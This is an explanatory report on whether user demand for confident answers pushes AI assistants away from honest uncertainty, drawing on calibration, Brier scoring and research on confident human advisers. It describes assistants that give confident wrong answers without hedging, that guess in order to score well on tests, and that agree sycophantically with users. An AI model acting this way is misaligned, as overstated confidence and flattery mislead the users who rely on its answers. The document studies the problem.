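# Does demand for confident answers push AI assistants away from honest uncertainty?

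## What honest uncertainty means and how demand could reduce it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on large language models, programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Developers then train the models further to give useful replies. Some of the replies are false, and the false ones tend to read just like the true ones. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a *Nature* paper largely from researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The researchers asked three popular assistants what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the assistants replied "I don't know".

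Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations and have several explanations for them. One is that commercial competition might push assistants to express more confidence than their accuracy warrants, because people often reward advisers who sound sure and AI companies compete for people's approval. Testing that idea requires distinguishing several things that people call "confidence" in everyday speech.

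### Calibration and overconfidence

Honest uncertainty means telling the user how likely an answer is to be wrong, as best the speaker can judge. The standard check on it comes from weather forecasting. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, restates a requirement that the statistician Philip Dawid introduced in 1982. It should rain on about 30% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other probability the forecaster uses. A forecaster who meets this requirement is well calibrated. A looser test requires only that the average forecast match how often it rained overall, but a forecaster can pass it by overstating the chance of rain on some days and understating it on others.

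Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, says each time that it is 90% sure, and gets 72 right. A well-calibrated assistant would get about 90 right. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 18, since it would typically shift the count by about three either way if the questions were unrelated. The assistant is overconfident, meaning that it expresses more certainty than its accuracy warrants. No single answer could have revealed this, because even a perfectly calibrated assistant is wrong one time in ten when it says it is 90% sure.

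An assistant can become better calibrated without knowing more. If the assistant had said "72% sure" each time, it would have made the same 28 mistakes, but its calibration gap would have been zero.

Most everyday answers don't include a percentage for confidence, so overconfidence usually shows in the wording or in the absence of any warning. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of several language models, found no hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers. The models hedged more often when they were wrong than when they were right (24.7% against 11.1%), but hedging was a weak sign of error. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, hedging scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some of the test questions deliberately left out a detail that the answer depended on, so the error rates don't show how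 often the models are wrong in ordinary use. The models attempted 471 answers to those questions, and in only 27 did they state an assumption or mention the gap before answering.

### A score that makes honesty pay

Calibration describes a record. It does not by itself give a speaker any reason to be honest, and for that someone has to keep score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. The rule that now carries Brier's name is short:

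penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence receives a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

If a speaker has a 70% chance of being right, knows it, and says 70%, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Saying 95% makes the penalty tiny when the answer is right but so large when it is wrong that the expected penalty rises to 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. Understating confidence also raises the expected penalty, as the middle column below shows.

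| What the speaker says (true chance 70%) | Expected Brier penalty | Expected penalty without the squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Squaring the distance between the stated probability and the outcome makes honest reporting the best policy. If the penalty were just the distance, this speaker would do best by claiming complete certainty, as the right-hand column shows. With the square, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the true chance and q is the stated one. The speaker cannot change the first term without learning more. The second term is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p.

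The overconfident assistant that got 72 of 100 answers right has an average penalty of 0.234. If it had stated 72% confidence, its penalty would have been 0.2016. The extra 0.0324 comes from its overconfidence and equals the square of the 18-point gap (0.18) between its stated confidence of 90% and its accuracy.

Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if speakers do best under it by reporting what they really believe. The psychologist J. Frank Yates described one such rule, the Brier score, as by far the most widely used summary of how well a set of forecasts matches events. He wrote that proper rules are thought to discourage hedging, which in this context means shading forecasts away from one's beliefs. In ordinary speech, and in most research on AI assistants, hedging means voicing doubt.

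Using a Brier score requires someone to find out what was true and penalize the speaker for errors. A user who asks an assistant for the date of an event, reads the reply and closes the window does neither. That user can reward only what is visible at the time, which includes the assistant's stated confidence.

### Abstention and sycophancy

A speaker can also abstain, or decline to answer, when their chance of being right is too low. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a question about a stranger's birthday. A guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, and the alternative is to say "I don't know".

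The post also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a hard test of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A later model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Its accuracy was two points lower, but it made about a third as many errors. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never errs, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but it would be useless.

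When an assistant answers instead of abstaining, its users may also become less willing to abstain. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With that advice available, participants almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and their confidence nearly doubled.

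Sycophancy is different from overconfidence. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, defines it as a systematic tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them. Suppose an assistant correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and the user replies, "I thought it was Sydney." Answering "You're right, it is Sydney" would be both sycophantic and overconfident, while "You may well be right, I'm not certain" would be sycophantic but sound humble. Evidence that users enjoy agreement therefore does not by itself show that they enjoy overconfidence.

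### What a listener may be reacting to

A listener who prefers one adviser because they "seemed more confident" could be responding to at least three things. The first is the adviser's manner, such as a steady voice, direct sentences and a lack of apologies. The second is how certain the adviser claims to be about the outcome. The third is whether the adviser gave an answer at all. An adviser can easily show either of the first two without the other. For example, a doctor can say in a steady voice that a treatment helps six patients in ten.

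If listeners care only about manner, an AI assistant can state honest odds in a confident manner without losing them. If they dislike the odds themselves, honesty hurts the AI company whenever the odds are poor. If only refusals put them off, the assistant can keep them by giving its best guess along with the odds. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* summarises experiments on human advisers, which suggest that people respond differently to a confident manner than to a claim of certainty.

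The separation is harder to maintain for the questions people typically ask a chatbot. *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, a review of psychological research, reports that people talk about how "confident" or "sure" they are when they lack knowledge, and about how "likely" something is when the event isn't settled yet, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. The year of a treaty is already settled, so uncertainty about it reflects a lack of knowledge. An assistant that says it is "60% sure it was 1848" is therefore giving a probability and also admitting a gap in its own knowledge, and a listener may think less of it for admitting that.

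### The hypothesis in four links

The commercial explanation consists of four linked claims, all of which must be true for user demand to make assistants less honest about uncertainty.

1. Users favour confident answers. Offered two answers of equal accuracy, they rate the surer one higher, or return more often to the assistant that gave it. This would fail if people, in conditions close to real use, liked a calibrated answer at least as well as an overconfident one.

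2. Firms observe this. The preference has to leave a mark in something a company records, such as thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side comparisons, return visits or cancelled subscriptions. People might complain about hedging in a survey and then go on using the product exactly as before. If confidence made no detectable difference in the records that companies consult, the taste for it could be real and still give them nothing to act on.

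3. Training and product choices follow. Companies collect preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers people liked better, and use them to build a reward model, a second model that scores answers and so steers the assistant's training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how a bias could travel this way: the people who compare answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, the reward model picks up their preference, and the assistant learns to produce what scores well. Evidence that companies noticed the preference and successfully trained against it would break this link. So would evidence that training on preference data leaves confidence where it was.

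4. Nothing offsets it. Users might verify answers and abandon an assistant that had misled them. Buyers who bear the cost of errors, such as hospitals or banks, might pay for admitted uncertainty, a counter-demand strong enough to change the product. Proof that either force cancels the pull toward confidence would break the chain here. A weaker force would only shorten the distance that assistants move.

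Finding that assistants are overconfident would not show that user demand made them so. Kalai and colleagues trace the guessing to developers' tests, which give no credit for "I don't know". That scoring could encourage guessing even if users did not prefer confident answers.

### Wei Xing's argument

The clearest public statement of the hypothesis is *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, a 2025 article for The Conversation by Wei Xing, a lecturer in mathematics at the University of Sheffield, which Live Science republished. Xing was responding to a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, which proposed that tests penalise wrong answers and state how sure the model should be before answering. Xing accepted that this would reduce hallucinations, but wrote that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, users accustomed to a confident answer to almost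 anything "would likely abandon such systems rapidly".

That prediction is about abstention and leaves open how users would respond to an assistant that answered every question and added "about 70% sure". Xing supports the prediction with an analogy to an air-quality monitoring project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with the display when it flagged uncertain measurements than when it showed confident readings, even if those readings later proved inaccurate. The article gives no figures for the drop.

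Xing calls the 30% figure a conservative estimate based on the paper's analysis, but the nearest figure in the paper is a hypothetical about birthdays. If 20% of them appear exactly once in the training text, a base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text, should get at least 20% of them wrong. That example doesn't apply to the mix of questions people ask ChatGPT. Xing also describes hallucinations as "mathematically inevitable", but Kalai and colleagues say they are inevitable only for base models. A program that had a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. This correction barely weakens Xing's main argument, because the program avoids hallucinating by abstaining, which Xing expects customers to reject. Introducing a podcast with Xing, the University of Sheffield similarly said that developers have the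 power to eliminate these errors but might choose to keep them.

Xing's second obstacle is that a model needs much more computation to weigh several possible answers and estimate its confidence than to simply reply. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate, because OpenAI is comparing knowing one's limits with knowing the answer. The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives Xing's claim some support. The safeguard they tried has the model answer twice, judge whether the two answers agree, and abstain if they don't. This takes three runs of the model instead of one, though they chose the method for its simplicity and note that more efficient ones exist.

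Xing made a large exception for AI systems that manage supply chains, trade on financial markets or diagnose patients. In these uses, a hallucination costs far more than the extra computation, so Xing thought the proposed remedies were viable, "even necessary". But Xing wrote that consumer products still dominated the priorities of AI development, and that their business incentives were "fundamentally misaligned with reducing hallucinations".

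## How people judge confident advisers

Psychologists were studying whether people favour confident advisers long before people could ask chatbots for advice. Many of their experiments use fictional advisers so that researchers can vary how confident an adviser sounds independently of how often the adviser is right. Among real advisers, confidence and accuracy are often correlated, but only weakly, so a listener may be sensible to trust the more confident of two.

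### Price and Stone's financial advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely a series of stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), the advisers predicted the same direction for every stock, but the overconfident one was 15 percentage points more confident, saying 80%, for example, when the other said 65%. Both therefore got the direction right on the same 18 of 24 stocks, and the students received feedback on how the advisers had done.

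In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Two thirds said they would rather hire that adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*. Price and Stone attributed this to what they called a confidence heuristic, the habit of treating an adviser's confidence as evidence of knowledge or accuracy. The students thought the overconfident adviser knew more. In the third experiment, the adviser's confidence also raised their estimate of how many calls that adviser had got right, although both advisers had got the same number right.

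The students may also have judged the advisers by asking who was closer on each stock, which is natural but misleading. By that count, the overconfident adviser won 18 times and the moderate one 6, because the more extreme forecast was closer whenever a stock moved in the direction both advisers favoured. But the overconfident adviser's losses were larger than the wins. If a stock has a 65% chance of rising, an adviser who says 80% gets a Brier penalty of 0.04 when it rises and 0.64 when it falls, while one who says 65% gets about 0.12 and 0.42. Over many such stocks, the overconfident adviser's penalty averages 0.25 and the moderate one's about 0.23. Only a student who kept a running average would have noticed that the moderate adviser was more accurate overall.

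### When a confident adviser turns out to be wrong

Three years later, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that confidence could reduce credibility, using courtroom witnesses instead of financial advisers. In one of its two experiments, described by Jarrett (2007) in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain, and in half the versions the witness mistakenly placed a campus thief's departure an hour and a half earlier than the victim did. The students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither made the mistake, but less credible when both did. An uncertain prosecution witness who made the mistake was as likely to produce a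 guilty verdict as a confident one who didn't.

In the other experiment, 103 participants compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants believed the confident witness at first, but switched to the unconfident one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. The mistake was not directly related to the accident, but it showed how far each witness's confidence could be trusted.

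The same group developed this into the calibration hypothesis. According to Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy when they have nothing else to go on. Once they can compare a speaker's confidence with the speaker's record, they judge the speaker by how well the two match. This comparison seems to take some maturity. In the experiments reported in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated informants, but children aged five and six did not.

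Listeners also consider whether the speaker had good reason to be confident. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, give the example of a witness who confidently identifies a passenger in a car, unaware that the passenger has an identical twin. In their experiments, strong evidence restored trust in a confident speaker who was wrong, and weak evidence damaged trust in one who was right. By that standard, an assistant that correctly guesses a stranger's birthday and states it as fact has earned no trust, though its user would need to know that it was guessing.

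Pozzi and Mazzarella describe confidence as a kind of commitment. A speaker who claims to be certain invites others to believe the claim and risks losing reputation if it proves false. This makes it reasonable to believe confident people as long as bluffers tend to get caught, because a bluffer who is never caught is believed without losing any reputation.

### What happens when checking is free, impossible or costly

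Price and Stone's students preferred overconfidence even though they had feedback, while the participants in the witness experiments turned against it after a single mistake. Sah and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how easily people could check the adviser, so they designed a task that let them separately vary the adviser's confidence, the adviser's accuracy and how easy it was to check.

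In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants spread their confidence over 14 ten-pound ranges between 90 and 230 pounds. They then read a message from an adviser who they were told had seen a full-body picture. The message named one range and gave a confidence level, such as 65%. Participants could revise their guess before learning the true weight. They earned tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes under a version of the quadratic scoring rule, a relative of the Brier score, so they did best by reporting what they believed.

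Each participant got one of four fictional advisers at random. The confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and the unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, an accurate adviser always named the right range, and an inaccurate one always missed by two to four ranges. For the last five, every adviser gave correct advice without a confidence level, and participants no longer learned the true weight. This let the researchers see how much each adviser's record still influenced participants.

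At the end, participants rated their adviser on six qualities, including competence, reliability and how much they trusted and liked the adviser. The average of the six was the adviser's credibility. Sah and colleagues also measured how far the advice moved people:

persuasiveness = |final guess − first guess| ÷ |advice − first guess|

A score of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means that the participant adopted it completely.

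Confidence slightly raised the credibility of accurate advisers, from 3.67 to 4.00. It lowered the credibility of inaccurate advisers by more, from 2.84 to 2.23. The calibration hypothesis predicts this pattern. Accurate advisers were also more persuasive than inaccurate ones (0.84 versus 0.54), but confidence made no significant difference to persuasiveness.

The second study had 377 participants and five photographs. Some participants learned after each photograph how close their adviser had been, others never learned, and the rest could buy the information for one lottery ticket. The table compares confident and unconfident advisers, averaging over accurate and inaccurate ones.

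| Feedback on the adviser | Credibility (confident / unconfident) | Persuasiveness (confident / unconfident) |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 3.40 / 3.62, not significant | 0.72 / 0.63, not significant |
| None | 3.54 / 3.20 | 0.93 / 0.60 |
| One ticket per photograph | No significant difference | 0.77 / 0.54 |

With free feedback, the results were similar to those of the first study. Confident advisers who were wrong again had the lowest credibility, at 2.39, compared with 2.98 for unconfident advisers who were wrong. Without feedback, participants could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, and confident advisers scored higher on both measures.

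People also rated a confident, accurate adviser as less credible when they couldn't see the adviser's record, but they followed the advice about as readily. The adviser's credibility was 4.41 when participants could see the record and 3.54 when they could not, while persuasiveness was about the same (0.84 and 0.89).

When participants had to give up a ticket to get feedback, 35% of those with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident adviser. Out of five chances, the first group bought it 0.63 times on average and the second group 1.58 times. Confidence therefore made participants less likely to get the feedback that could have shown it was unjustified. Among participants who never bought feedback, confident advisers scored 0.83 for persuasiveness and unconfident ones 0.42. Among those who did buy it, the scores were almost identical (0.67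 and 0.68). The comparison between buyers and non-buyers is weaker evidence than the rest, because participants chose whether to buy feedback.

The feedback was expensive, since participants could earn at most two tickets on a photograph. It also arrived only after they had submitted a final guess, so it could help only with later photographs. It isn't surprising that participants bought it only about 22% of the time. But the price was the same for everyone, so it doesn't explain why people with confident advisers bought less.

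Listeners may be only partly mistaken in finding confident advisers more persuasive. An adviser who is 30% sure of a range is saying that the range is probably wrong, so it makes sense to move less towards that advice. The mistake is giving full weight to an adviser who claims to be 95% sure without any evidence that their stated confidence matches their accuracy.

Sah and colleagues offer several reasons why feedback did not protect Price and Stone's students. The students made no forecasts and apparently had no money at stake, so they may have paid less attention. The two financial advisers were also right equally often. A gap of 15 points may have been too small to notice, but it is easy to notice when an adviser who claims 95% confidence is wrong five times in a row.

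### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

In all these experiments the confident adviser made a stronger claim than the unconfident one, so it is hard to tell whether listeners disliked the uncertainty or the person expressing it. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Most were about baseball or basketball games due to be played that day. Participants received advice based on betting markets, made a prediction that could earn them money, and rated the advice.

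The researchers varied the adviser's apparent confidence by adding or leaving out the words "I am not sure". They separately varied whether the advice itself expressed uncertainty. Some advisers said flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win. In examples from Chicago Booth, others said that the Cubs had a 57% chance of winning or were "more likely" to win, or that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points.

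Participants marked down advisers who said "I am not sure". They did not mark down ranges, and they rated a 57% chance, or "about" a 57% chance, more highly than a flat prediction. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by an economist, quotes further results from the paper. Advice in the form "I am X% confident that" did as well as flat certainty. Saying a team would "probably" win did worse, even though "probably" and "more likely" mean much the same. Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice.

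In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisers. When one made flat predictions and the other gave approximate chances, 82.4% picked the one who gave chances if that adviser was second, and 83.8% did if that adviser was first.

Gaertig and Simmons showed that advisers need not hide the odds, but left open whether advisers benefit from exaggerating them. Their conclusion that advisers "do not have a realistic incentive to be overconfident" therefore goes further than their evidence. In their own laboratory study, people liked uncertain advice more when it came with a larger probability. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, reports that participants viewed figures such as 73% or 85% more favourably than figures close to 50%, apparently because they found the higher figures more informative. An adviser who knows that the true chance is 57% could thus gain by saying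 72%. Price and Stone's overconfident adviser exaggerated in this way, and most of the students wanted to hire him.

Participants in the sports studies also never saw an adviser who had been certain turn out to be wrong, because they were judging forecasts of games that had not yet been played. Sah and colleagues found that confidence was most persuasive when people had no feedback, but Gaertig and Simmons found no reward for certainty in a similar situation. The most likely reason is that the advice differed in how useful it was when uncertain. Someone who hears that a team has a 57% chance of winning still knows which team to back, whereas an adviser who is only 30% sure of a person's weight gives the listener little to act on.

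In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people act on uncertain numerical advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants predicted points in basketball and American football games, hits in baseball games, deaths from COVID-19, or other people's preferences. After making a prediction, they saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a best guess, such as a total of 45 points for two football teams. Others also saw a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's for a possible bonus.

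In 11 of the 12 studies, people were more likely to follow the advice when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The pattern held for narrower and wider intervals, for better and worse advice, and whether or not participants could see the adviser's past performance.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest two explanations. People who know that the future is uncertain may find an adviser more believable for admitting it. Alternatively, people may use the interval to check their own guesses. Someone who guessed 70 points and then reads that the total will probably be between 30 and 60 has a reason to abandon the guess. If the second explanation accounts for most of the effect, people may be following the advice because it makes them doubt themselves, and an interval that was too narrow might do that even better. The studies compared an interval with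 no interval, so they don't show how an honest interval would fare against an overconfident one.

### Choosing whom to ask

Users of AI assistants also choose which assistant to use. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, studied this kind of choice in nine experiments at the University of Oxford, with 360 participants in the final analysis. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, or when twentieth-century events had happened. After spending some time with each of two computer-generated advisers, they chose which one to hear from on each question. None of the advisers expressed any confidence, so the results apply only to agreement and accuracy.

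Without feedback, people tended to choose the adviser who agreed with them more often. They picked that adviser 61% of the time in the dots task and 63% in the dates task. When participants learned the correct dates during the familiarisation stage, the figure was 52%, but the drop from 63% was not statistically significant.

Favouring advisers who agree with you is somewhat reasonable, because agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Participants in the dots task were right about 71% of the time. An adviser who was right 80% of the time, independently of them, would agree with them when both were right or both were wrong, which comes to 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.20, or about 63%. An adviser who was right 60% of the time would agree with them only about 54% of the time. Participants did choose the more accurate adviser slightly more often (57%), without ever learning the answers. Agreement is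 no longer evidence of accuracy when the adviser is sycophantic.

Jaquiery and Yeung then offered a choice between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one. Participants without feedback showed no consistent preference, although the researchers had expected them to favour the agreeable adviser. They chose that adviser 46% of the time in the dots task and 51% in the dates task, and some participants strongly favoured each adviser. With feedback, the agreeable adviser's share fell to 17%. This preference for the accurate adviser was the largest preference in any of the nine experiments.

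### When confidence pays

Feedback changed people's behaviour in the Oxford experiments much as it did in the weight-guessing ones, but outside the laboratory people often get none. Sah and colleagues contrast weather forecasters and sports tipsters, whose records are easy to check, with political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague or too distant to check. They expect overconfidence to hurt the forecasters and tipsters and to help the candidates and consultants. Some of an AI assistant's answers are easy to check and others are not. A programmer finds out quickly whether a line of code runs, but someone who asks about the causes of a war may never find out whether the answer was right.

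Occasional checking may not be enough to expose ordinary overconfidence. Suppose an assistant says it is 90% sure but is right 72% of the time. If a user checks five unrelated answers, there is about a 57% chance that at least four are correct, which looks consistent with the 90% claim. The inaccurate advisers in the weight-guessing task were much easier to catch because they were wrong every time. An adviser who is modestly overconfident and only sometimes wrong can keep most of the benefits of confidence for a long time.

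Advisers also benefit from sounding confident when admitting uncertainty would make them seem incompetent. "I am not sure" draws attention to a shortcoming in the adviser, while "a 57% chance" describes the game. Listeners are probably more willing to accept odds when they think nobody could know the answer. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers regarded moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but that this effect disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested something close to the opposite, as students who scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy thinking hard, leaned more towards the overconfident adviser. Nobody knows tonight's baseball score in advance, so an adviser can give odds without seeming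 ignorant, but giving odds on a settled fact, such as the capital of Australia, reveals that the adviser doesn't know it. The sports experiments therefore offer only partial reassurance that advisers can express honest uncertainty on factual questions without seeming less competent.

Some listeners need a single answer for practical reasons, whatever they think of the adviser. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* draws on its author's work as an economist producing population projections for local councils, whose planners usually want one number for each year. The planners know that the future is uncertain, but they have to explain the figures to elected officials, and one number is easier to explain. Participants in the sports experiments only had to place a bet, without defending the odds to anyone else.

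## What competition does to advisers, forecasters and pundits

In most of the experiments above, researchers decided how confident each adviser sounded, but people who sell advice decide this for themselves and can see what sells. Competition could therefore increase overconfidence, either because advisers exaggerate to win customers or because customers choose advisers who were already overconfident.

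### Selling advice in the laboratory

*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports three experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. In the first, advisers competed for customers. In the second, each adviser dealt with one customer and had no rivals. The third tested whether competition had the same effect when some advisers were better than others.

Ariely (2009), in *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise*, describes the game used in what appears to be an early version of this work. Volunteers guessed the weights of people in photographs and earned money for correct guesses. Before each guess, they bought advice from one of four advisers, who were also volunteers. An adviser might put a 70% chance on 170–179 pounds and 15% on each of the neighbouring ranges, while a more confident one might put 100% on a single range. Buyers saw each adviser's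 percentages before choosing, but not the weight ranges they applied to. They therefore had to choose by confidence and past results, because they couldn't tell whether an adviser's guess was plausible or matched their own.

In an eight-round game, more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, which reproduces a 2009 New Scientist report. The advisers' answers became increasingly precise over the rounds but, according to Ariely, no more accurate. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but confidence still influenced them more than past mistakes did.

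The escalation disappeared when buyers only decided whether to buy from one adviser. Advisers were overconfident in both arrangements, and it helped them sell in both, so this comparison is needed to isolate the effect of competition. An adviser without rivals only has to seem more useful than the customer's own guess. But if there are three rivals who all claim to be 80% sure, an adviser who claims 90% is likely to get the sale. Radzevick and Moore found that this rivalry made advisers more overconfident than the wish to sell alone did.

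Moore partly defended the buyers, because people give narrower ranges on subjects they know well. That defence is strongest when advisers differ in quality, because buyers might then be able to use confidence to identify the better ones. But in the third experiment, competition increased overconfidence even when advisers varied in quality.

The game made confidence unusually noticeable because buyers compared rows of percentages and saw none of the advice. This may explain why the result conflicts with one described earlier, in which most people preferred a sports forecaster who gave approximate chances to one who made definite predictions. Those participants could read the forecasts, and they knew that nobody could be sure of the score.

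Besides advisers who sincerely overrate their own accuracy, there may be some who exaggerate on purpose. Gaertig and Simmons cite Van Zant (2022), among others, as evidence that advisers sometimes knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to gain by it. These advisers could stop as soon as exaggerating no longer helped them, whereas sincere ones would first have to discover their error. Advisers may also be wrong about whether exaggerating helps. Gaertig and Simmons found that adding a confidence interval generally made people more willing to follow advice, but their participants were choosing between an adviser's forecast and their own, so an adviser with rivals might still have reason to exaggerate.

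### Political experts and the media

Optimists about the news media, by contrast, expect that if experts compete for the attention of editors who care about quality, those with poor records will disappear from the screen. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this idea in a 20-year project, described in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and summarised in a newspaper article. Hundreds of experts made thousands of predictions about the futures of dozens of countries.

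Tetlock explained in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that he scored the experts' probability forecasts by how close they came to what happened. When the experts were 90% sure something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

Experts who predicted dramatic change did much worse. "Boomsters" forecast, for example, peace in the Middle East or a Dow Jones index of 36,000 within ten years, while "doomsters" expected countries such as Canada and Nigeria to break up. The table gives Tetlock's figures for forecasts made between 1985 and 2005 and the Brier penalties they imply if every forecast in a group had the same probability.

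| Experts | Stated chance | How often it happened | Brier penalty | Penalty for stating the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boomsters | 65% | 15% | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Doomsters | 70% | 12% | 0.44 | 0.11 |

Someone who answered "50%" to every question would have received a penalty of 0.25 and beaten both groups.

Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events through one big theory such as libertarianism or Marxism, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and often use words like "however". Foxes made fewer mistakes. Hedgehogs were more confident, got more media attention, turned up more often in Google searches and rarely faced consequences for being wrong.

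Confidence is only one possible reason why overconfident experts become prominent. Tetlock asks readers to imagine a television executive choosing between two experts on Saudi Arabia. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup, and the other weighs several forces and concludes that little will probably change. The first is more certain but also has a far better story. An expert who was 99% sure that nothing would happen might get no more airtime than the second. Fame could also make experts more confident, so the link between prominence and overconfidence doesn't show which came first.

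Tetlock puts only part of the blame on the audience. Even viewers who value accuracy can't easily tell that they lose some of it when they switch from a fox to a hedgehog, because nobody publishes pundits' accuracy scores. He suggested keeping public records of them, hoping this would make pundits humbler. Forecasting tournaments work on the same principle, and in 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence community launched a series much larger than any Tetlock had run. Tournament forecasters also compete, but for better accuracy scores instead of bigger audiences.

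### Followers on StockTwits

Financial influencers compete for followers much as pundits compete for airtime, and researchers can compare their posts with later share prices. In *Finfluencers*, Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) studied StockTwits, a social network where investors swap ideas about shares. They analysed 72 million posts from July 2013 to January 2017 and measured the skill of 29,475 users. Many of these users had too few followers to be influencers in the usual sense. The median user had ten, although the most popular had almost half a million.

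For each positive or negative view that a user posted about a stock, the researchers looked at the stock's return over the next 20 trading days, or about a month. They subtracted the return that a standard model would have predicted from wider market movements, leaving what economists call the abnormal return. A user's score was then:

measured skill = average of (view × abnormal return)

A positive view counts as +1 and a negative view as −1. If a stock beats its predicted return by 3%, a user who praised it gains 3 points and a user who criticised it loses 3. The average score was −0.67% a month, so the typical user's followers would have done slightly better by ignoring the advice.

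Luck strongly affects these scores. The median standard error, which measures how far chance might typically move a user's score, was 2.86 points. Kakhbod and colleagues therefore treated each score as true skill plus luck, and estimated which mix of skilled and unskilled users would best explain the scores. They put 29% of users in the skilled group and 17% in an unskilled group whose advice neither helped nor hurt. The other 55% were "antiskilled", meaning that their advice was worse than useless. (The total is 101% because of rounding.) Following skilled users would have earned abnormal returns of up to 2.6% a month, and following antiskilled ones would have lost 2.3%. The model estimates the size of each group better than it identifies the members, and fewer than 3% of users were unambiguously skilled.

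Users with more followers were less likely to be skilled and more likely to be antiskilled. The researchers counted followers in February 2018, a year after the posts ended, which gave investors time to notice who was usually wrong. Kakhbod and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a 2025 version of the paper.

One reason may be that less skilled users posted more, which made them more visible. Their posts were also more positive, but both patterns were weak. A user who posted ten times as often as another was about 3 percentage points less likely to be skilled. A user whose opinions were all positive was also about 3 points less likely to be skilled than one whose opinions were positive half the time. Swiss Finance Institute's *Finfluencers under the Microscope*, a summary of the research, concludes that frequent, entertaining posts seemed to matter most for popularity.

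The study did not measure how confident users were. The "confidence level" for each post in its data rates the reliability of a computer program's classification of that post. The closest evidence is that skilled users usually stayed neutral and occasionally took a strong view, whereas the others were persistently too optimistic. Followers of the optimistic users may have enjoyed the optimism itself. Kakhbod and colleagues also suggest that people prefer to follow users who invest the way they do. That preference for agreement would be more relevant to sycophancy than to overconfidence.

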